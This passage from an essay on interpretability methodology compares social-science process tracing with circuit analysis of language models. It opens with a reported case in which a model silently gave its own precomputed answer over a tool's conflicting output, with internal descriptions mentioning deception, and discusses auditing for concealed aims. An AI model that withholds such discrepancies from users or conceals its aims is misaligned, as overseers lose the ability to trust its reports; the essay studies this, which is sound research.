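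The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before it used the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

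An engineer who wants the model to report such conflicts needs to know why it gave 491 without comment rather than 491 with a warning. The explanation should include the answer the model had worked out in advance, because that suggests a repair, such as training it to compare its own answer with the tool's. It can leave out how the model did the arithmetic, and probably the remarks about deception. If the repair works on new problems, and the model still uses tools properly when it has no answer of its own, the engineer may never need to know more. A wrong explanation would waste some time, but these tests would expose the error.

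For an auditor looking for concealed aims, the remarks about deception are the most important part of the case. The auditor needs to know where they appeared, how many tokens the researchers read and how often such descriptions are false. The auditor also needs the model's instructions, because a model told to keep tool outputs hidden might stay silent for that reason alone. The report can leave out the arithmetic and most of the attribution graph, which confirms where 491 came from but not why the model didn't mention 492. It must include the parts nobody could interpret, since a concealed aim could be there. Even with all of this, one transcript can supply an innocent explanation of one answer but can't show that the model has no concealed aims.

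A scientist might want to know when language models use their own calculations instead of a tool's output. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* classifies explanations partly by how widely they generalise, and a single case is only a start towards showing that. The scientist can ignore the number 491 and the features that represent it, but needs many problems of varying difficulty, several models and, above all, the cases that don't fit the explanation. If the explanation is right, a model should follow the tool more often on sums that are too hard for it to work out in advance. Anyone can test that prediction without looking inside the model, but showing that an answer worked out in advance was the reason would require looking inside.

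All three readers can agree on what happened, much as Weber thought researchers with different values could accept the same proof. They disagree only about what to leave out, and each would cut something that another needs. Whoever writes a public report usually can't know which of them will read it. A short account for one stated purpose is still reasonable if the rest of the record is available, including the failed checks and the parts that nobody could interpret. In this case Anthropic redacted the model's instructions. An engineer at the company can look them up, but an outside auditor can't tell how strongly they encouraged the model to keep quiet.

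## Which social-science criteria carry over to neural networks?

Engineers and auditors need different reports, but political scientists who use process tracing, the study of the causal steps within a single case, have a standard for explanations that does not depend on the reader. According to Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* (2015), psychologists coined the term around 1970 for research on how people reach decisions, and the political scientist Alexander George began using it for historical cases in 1979. A process tracer might ask how a civil war led to democracy in El Salvador, then search archives and interview participants for evidence of each step. Researchers who look for circuits also want to trace causal steps inside a particular system, so if any social-science criterion carries over to neural networks, it should be one from process tracing.

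### When can a process tracer stop?

Researchers can always divide a historical process into smaller steps, so they need to know when they have done enough. Bennett and Checkel advise them to stop gathering a particular kind of evidence when more of it would only repeat what they have. For example, nobody needs to hear an animal quack a thousand times to find out whether it is a duck. This advice is sensible, but a researcher could follow it and never look at half of the steps.

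Process tracers use hoop tests, which an explanation must pass to stay in contention, much as a detective drops a suspect who was abroad at the time of the crime. In *What makes process tracing good?*, Waldner (2014) points out that one explanation of a war could pass such a test while its three known rivals fail, even though nobody has examined how the supposed cause led to the war. Waldner wanted a stopping rule that would settle how much more work is necessary.

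Under his completeness standard, a researcher may stop once four conditions are met. First, the researcher must draw a causal graph (a diagram of variables joined by arrows) whose variables are jointly sufficient for the outcome. Second, events in the case must match each variable. Third, every arrow needs a mechanism, with evidence that it operated in this case. Fourth, the researcher must eliminate rival explanations, either by testing them or by showing that they cannot meet the other conditions.

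The books that Waldner reviews show why he wants separate conditions. Hendrik Spruyt explained the rise of the French state partly by what town merchants wanted from a ruler. But French kings allied with the towns while German kings sided with the lords, and a theory about merchants does not explain that difference. Spruyt's graph lacks at least one variable, so it is not sufficient. Philip Gorski argued that Calvinism strengthened the Dutch state by making people more disciplined. Waldner accepts that the Dutch had both strict churches and an effective army, so the events match Gorski's graph. But one of its arrows has no mechanism, because Gorski could offer only a possible "elective affinity" between religious and military discipline.

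Elisabeth Wood's study of El Salvador does much better. Waldner's diagram of her argument has seven variables. Landowners relied on force to keep wages low, so they wanted a dictatorship, which provoked an uprising. The war ruined export farming and shifted the landowners' money into trade, where they no longer needed to repress workers. They came to accept democracy and bargained with the rebels, and the country held free elections. Wood has abundant evidence that the economy changed, but less that the landowners' politics changed with it. Her evidence for the political change relies on one coffee grower to represent the whole elite.

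Bennett and Checkel object that it is unclear who could meet such a demanding standard. Some steps will always lack evidence, and others will lie at a finer level than the researcher chose to study. The second point exposes a weakness in the stopping rule, which covers when to stop tracing a given graph but not how finely to draw it. Wood, for example, could have used four variables or forty. Waldner concedes that he has not yet said how to determine when a graph is fully sufficient.

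### Testing only the links in dispute

Thorough tracing also takes a lot of time and effort. Wood's work on El Salvador took fifteen years. In another chapter of the same book, Frank Schimmelfennig proposes "efficient" process tracing, which examines only the links where rival theories conflict. The researcher starts with a case where a cause and an outcome already seem to go together, and writes down beforehand what each theory predicts about the steps between them. The researcher first tests a link that is crucial to at least one theory and contradicted by another, drops any theory that clearly fails, and moves on to the next such link until one theory is left.

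Schimmelfennig applies this rule to his own 2003 book on how the European Union and NATO came to admit formerly communist countries. The existing EU members had little to gain, since the newcomers were poorer and would compete for subsidies and dilute the old members' votes. Yet the countries invited were those that had become stable democracies, as if the members were following a norm that any liberal European state may join. Schimmelfennig wanted to know how the norm had worked. Governments might have followed it out of habit or conviction, or good arguments might have persuaded them. Or they might have remained selfish but found it hard to argue in public against values they claimed to hold.

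He checked five things: what the applicants wanted, what the members wanted, how the organisations first reacted, how they then reached a decision, and what happened in later rounds of enlargement. The members' selfish aims and evasive first reactions ruled out explanations based on habit or conviction. The negotiations that followed fitted selfish governments constrained by their own rhetoric better than honest persuasion. In hindsight, he considers two of the checks redundant, because all four accounts could have been true whatever the applicants wanted, and the later rounds were not needed to decide between them.

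Schimmelfennig acknowledges the method's drawbacks. It replaces the full story with snapshots. A theory may win early even though it would have failed on a later link, or on one that nobody disputed. The method also discourages the discovery of new mechanisms, and he does not recommend it to people who want research to guide policy. A researcher who draws up the list of disputed links can also favour one side without meaning to, as his criticism of a book by Andrew Moravcsik shows. Moravcsik compared theories of European integration by what governments wanted, how they bargained and which institutions they chose. He left out how earlier integration changes what governments want later, which is the central claim of one of the rival theories.

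The dispute over how small networks combine card shuffles shows how this could go wrong in interpretability. Stander and colleagues tested the step on which the two accounts differed, and the results favoured their own account. Under Schimmelfennig's rule they could have stopped there, but Wu and colleagues later found a third account that explained what both groups had seen. Comparing two theories only with each other cannot show that both are incomplete. The risk is greater for an auditor, because a concealed aim could be in a part of the network that nobody thought worth disputing.

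### A circuit against the four conditions

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small is a fair test of Waldner's standard because few circuits have been studied as much. Its attention heads already form a causal graph, which runs from the heads that detect the repeated name to the name movers that copy the other name.

The graph is sufficient only in a limited sense. Its 26 heads recovered 87% of the network's average preference for the right name, but with every neuron still switched on. The number of heads needed also depends heavily on the test. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), three heads were enough to pass a threshold of 0.9 on the same task, while no pair scored above 0.466. An average also doesn't explain individual cases. GPT-2 Small was right on only 79.7% of the sentences used in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), and a graph that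 produces the right name does not explain the errors on the rest.

Even a partly sufficient graph is hard to find. Rai and colleagues used an automatic method to search GPT-2 for circuits for this task. The circuits scored between −0.85 and 0.40 on the same kinds of sentence that the method had used to select them. A score of 1 would match the whole network, and 0 is no better than removing everything. These scores are very low, though they are not directly comparable with the 87%.

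The circuit does best on matching events to variables, because anyone can run a sentence through the network and look up what each head did. Wang and colleagues also checked their labels separately, which gave them better evidence than most historians have that an event fits its description. When they passed a name through any of the three main name movers, it was among the five most likely outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

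The mechanisms are partly known. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) gives evidence that the network depends on detecting the repeated name. Removing a few directions from the activations at the second "John" reduced GPT-2 Small's score to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. But the circuit does not explain what the neurons contribute, or how backup heads take over when researchers remove the name movers.

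The condition about rival explanations is the furthest from being met. One rival is that the network avoids the most recent name. An experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against this, although they did not design it for that purpose. Mentioning Mary again in the middle of the text caused many more errors, even though John was still the most recent name. A network that used only recency would have been unaffected. But Wang and colleagues did not list rival procedures and test each one, and they could not explain why the circuit and the network sometimes responded so differently to the same damage.

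By Waldner's standard, then, the circuit resembles a good but unfinished case study. Researchers could try to finish it by adding parts, but this creates a problem that his conditions do not address. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) concerns a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right label. With 189 heads, the margin for one kind of label was 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the intact model. The larger circuit is sufficient for the right answer, but it omits heads that worked against that answer, so it does not explain why the intact model favoured it less strongly. The whole network would also be sufficient, so Waldner's standard needs something like minimality to exclude such explanations. Political scientists could borrow that criterion from interpretability.

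### Four other comparisons

Most of the other criteria from the social sciences also have a counterpart in research on networks, but none is an exact match.

| Social science | Closest counterpart for networks | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Value relevance | Selection by the reader's purpose | Values pick out what is worth explaining. A purpose such as repairing a fault also limits the detail, and a failed repair can expose a bad choice. |
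| Leverage | Description length | A theory gains leverage by explaining new kinds of fact. Description length covers only data chosen in advance, but bits are easier to count than causes. |
| Ideal types | Simplified causal models | A mismatch does not refute an ideal type. A causal model of a network is wrong if changing its variables and changing the matching parts have different effects. |
| Thick description | Close reading of examples that activate a neuron or feature | Anthropologists ask what an act meant to the people involved. What a text means to a reader may not be what the network uses it for. |

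Description length seems the most useful of the four criteria because it gives a number, but that number can mislead in the cases that matter most. Suppose a model misbehaves on ten inputs out of a million. Identifying each one takes about 20 bits, so listing them all takes about 200. Any longer explanation of the misbehaviour would score worse than the list, unless it also covered something else.

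The usual way of reading examples closely has a different weakness, because researchers tend to look at what activates a neuron and not at how the neuron affects the model's output. Llama's "John" neuron activates on texts about password cracking and texts about the Bible, which have no obvious connection unless one also looks at the word the neuron makes more likely.

Ideal types may be worth borrowing unchanged. "Find the names, rule out the repeated one and output the other" is a poor complete description of GPT-2 Small, but it is a good standard of comparison because it highlights the network's errors as things to explain. Researchers who use it this way should say so, since readers will otherwise take it as a claim about what the network does.

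### Societies and networks as objects of study

Process tracers have particular trouble showing that one event caused the next, a problem the philosopher Yafeng Wang discusses in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (2026). Suppose a campaign for free health care in Ghana leads the public to demand it, and the government then gives way. Surveys and minutes of meetings can show that the public made the demand and that ministers changed their minds, but not that ministers would have held firm if the public had kept quiet.

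One remedy is to compare the case with similar ones in which the supposed cause was missing. Kristin Bakke's study of the Second Chechen War found that foreign fighters arrived, training camps opened, and local rebels turned to suicide bombing. Rosa Runhardt replied that Bakke needed comparable wars without foreign fighters, which are hard to find. Yafeng Wang suggests looking instead at the details of the outcome. Petrol and faulty wiring can both burn down a house, but they leave different marks. Wang presents this as a partial solution, which helps when the possible causes have distinctive effects.

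Researchers who study a network can remove one step and run the same input again. Wood had to argue at length that the war changed El Salvador's economy and that the new economy then brought democracy, because the war might have caused both separately. In a network, researchers could test such a claim by holding the middle step fixed, changing the first and checking whether the outcome still changes. They can also repeat training to see which parts of the result are accidental, which nobody can do with a civil war. *Same behavior, different mechanism* also covers five networks with the same design and training recipe but different random starting points. In each of them, exactly one pair of heads was enough to pass the threshold for choosing the right name, whereas the original GPT-2 Small needed three.

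The second advantage is that researchers can observe every activation in a network, whereas social scientists may lack letters that were lost or minutes that are classified. *Process Tracing with Causal Models* describes process tracing as using the observed variables in a causal graph to infer the unobserved ones. Wood, for example, could not observe what landowners privately thought about democracy, so she had to infer it from what they did. Access to the activations makes it much easier to check what happened in a network, but researchers still have to infer the variables in the graph, because a variable such as "has detected the repeated name" is an interpretation of the activations.

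The record also covers less than it appears to, because a complete trace of one answer spans only a fraction of a second. A historian usually wants to know how a situation came about, and for a network that would mean explaining its training. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training, observes that most work on circuits, often based on a single saved version of a model, describes what the model computes but not why those computations developed. Simon and colleagues see the same gap. Without records from training, a researcher who asks why GPT-2 Small has backup heads is in much the same position as a historian whose sources have been destroyed.

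The third difference, which is less certain than the other two, concerns meaning. Geertz could have put every event in the right order and still been wrong about what the trade pact meant to Cohen, and Cohen could have told him so. It is disputed whether a network's states mean anything to the network. If they do not, a label such as "Texas" is correct as long as it captures what a component responds to and what it does. If they do, a report could be right about every cause and still be wrong about what the states mean to the network.

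Whether a model has intentions hardly matters when explaining how it answers a question about state capitals. It matters more when a report uses words like "deception", as the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations did in the case of the rigged tool. The word might mean that the model intended to mislead, or only that it had detected a discrepancy. An investigator can ask a person or a model which it was, but the model's reply is another output that needs explaining. Until there is a better way to decide, a report should describe what the internal state does and present any claim about intention as a separate hypothesis.

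### Borrowing from other fields

At least one study has used process tracing on AI systems, though not on a network's internals. *Geist in the Machine* (2026) concerns an AI tutor in which one component drafts replies and another criticises them. An experiment had shown that certain prompts changed the tutor's replies considerably, but not how they did so. The follow-up study traces individual dialogues from the prompt through the logged criticism to the final reply, then checks the pattern across many dialogues and with other models. The log records everything the components wrote to each other, but it does not show whether those messages reflect what the models computed.

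In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn draw on the early history of the natural sciences to argue that researchers in a young field should spend more time looking at individual observations and less on summary statistics. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points with the same averages, spread and correlation that look very different when plotted. In their own group's work on a method for training sparse autoencoders, the statistics looked promising until someone looked at the features and found that the statistics were misleading.

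Schimmelfennig's approach suits European integration better than neural networks because testing one theory against another works when researchers already know the plausible theories. A physicist in the 1800s who compared the available explanations of why the Sun shines would have missed nuclear physics. Scholars of European integration could draw on decades of debate, whereas interpretability researchers still disagree about whether "feature" is a useful concept.

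Olah and Jermyn separate real findings from accidents by looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern too detailed to be noise or a product of the instrument. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century, he needed no statistics to show that they were there, even if he had looked at a hundred dull specimens first. This is a good argument about whether something exists, but a single striking example can't show how much of a network an explanation covers. The pattern may also come from the input rather than the network. Olah and Jermyn warn that some pictures of what a network attends to look orderly only because the original photograph was. The meaningful-looking features that sparse autoencoders find in random networks may likewise come from order in the text.

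Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2025) draw on linguistic anthropology in *Toward cultural interpretability*. They closely read a conversation between a person and a chatbot to see how the two produce meaning together. They propose studying how language relates to culture, how it varies between groups of speakers, and how a choice of words can point to a social situation, as "sir" does. They hope research on how models represent these relationships will help anthropologists, and help developers serve people who speak in different ways.

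Thick description applies most naturally to conversations between users and chatbots, because the user, at least, certainly means something by their words. A close reading might show that a user's "fine" was a complaint and that the chatbot replied as though it were consent, but it would not show which part of the network was responsible. Jones and colleagues use one conversation to demonstrate that such a field is possible, so it is too early to judge what the field would add to a study of circuits.

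The proposal closest to Waldner's comes from neuroscience. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several claims that researchers tend to conflate. Information may be present in a network without the network using it. A component may affect the outcome without doing the job that researchers attribute to it. A list of components with known jobs does not explain how they depend on one another.

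Their best example of the second mistake comes from songbirds. When researchers briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song falls apart at once, which suggests that the region produces the song. But if they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. Silencing it had disturbed other regions that depend on it. In language models, an ablation can instead understate a head's role, because later components partly make up for the missing head, by an amount that varies between inputs. The effect of an ablation is therefore evidence that an arrow exists, but not of how it works. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what a component is supposed to do, then predicting which later quantities should change and which should not.

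They recommend comparing several interventions to find out how components depend on one another. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both halves of its brain show preparatory activity. If researchers briefly silence one half, its activity soon returns to the right pattern, but if they silence both, the pattern does not return before the mouse has to move. This suggests that each half can restore the other. The study of algorithmic cores found something similar in five language models other than GPT-2 Small. Removing a few directions at either the repeated name or the end of the sentence left the models with much of their ability to choose between the names, while removing directions at both places left them close to guessing. When the researchers removed more directions, doing so at one place was enough to have this effect in some of the models, so how redundant a network looks depends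 on how much of it they remove.

Unlike Waldner, Hu and colleagues give no stopping rule. In the last step of their procedure, researchers ask whether neurons, features or circuits were the right things to study, and may then start again with a different answer. That is reasonable while researchers keep revising their views about the parts of a network, but it means that a researcher with a finished graph cannot tell whether it is ready to publish. With Waldner's standard, the researcher could at least identify which arrows still lack a mechanism.
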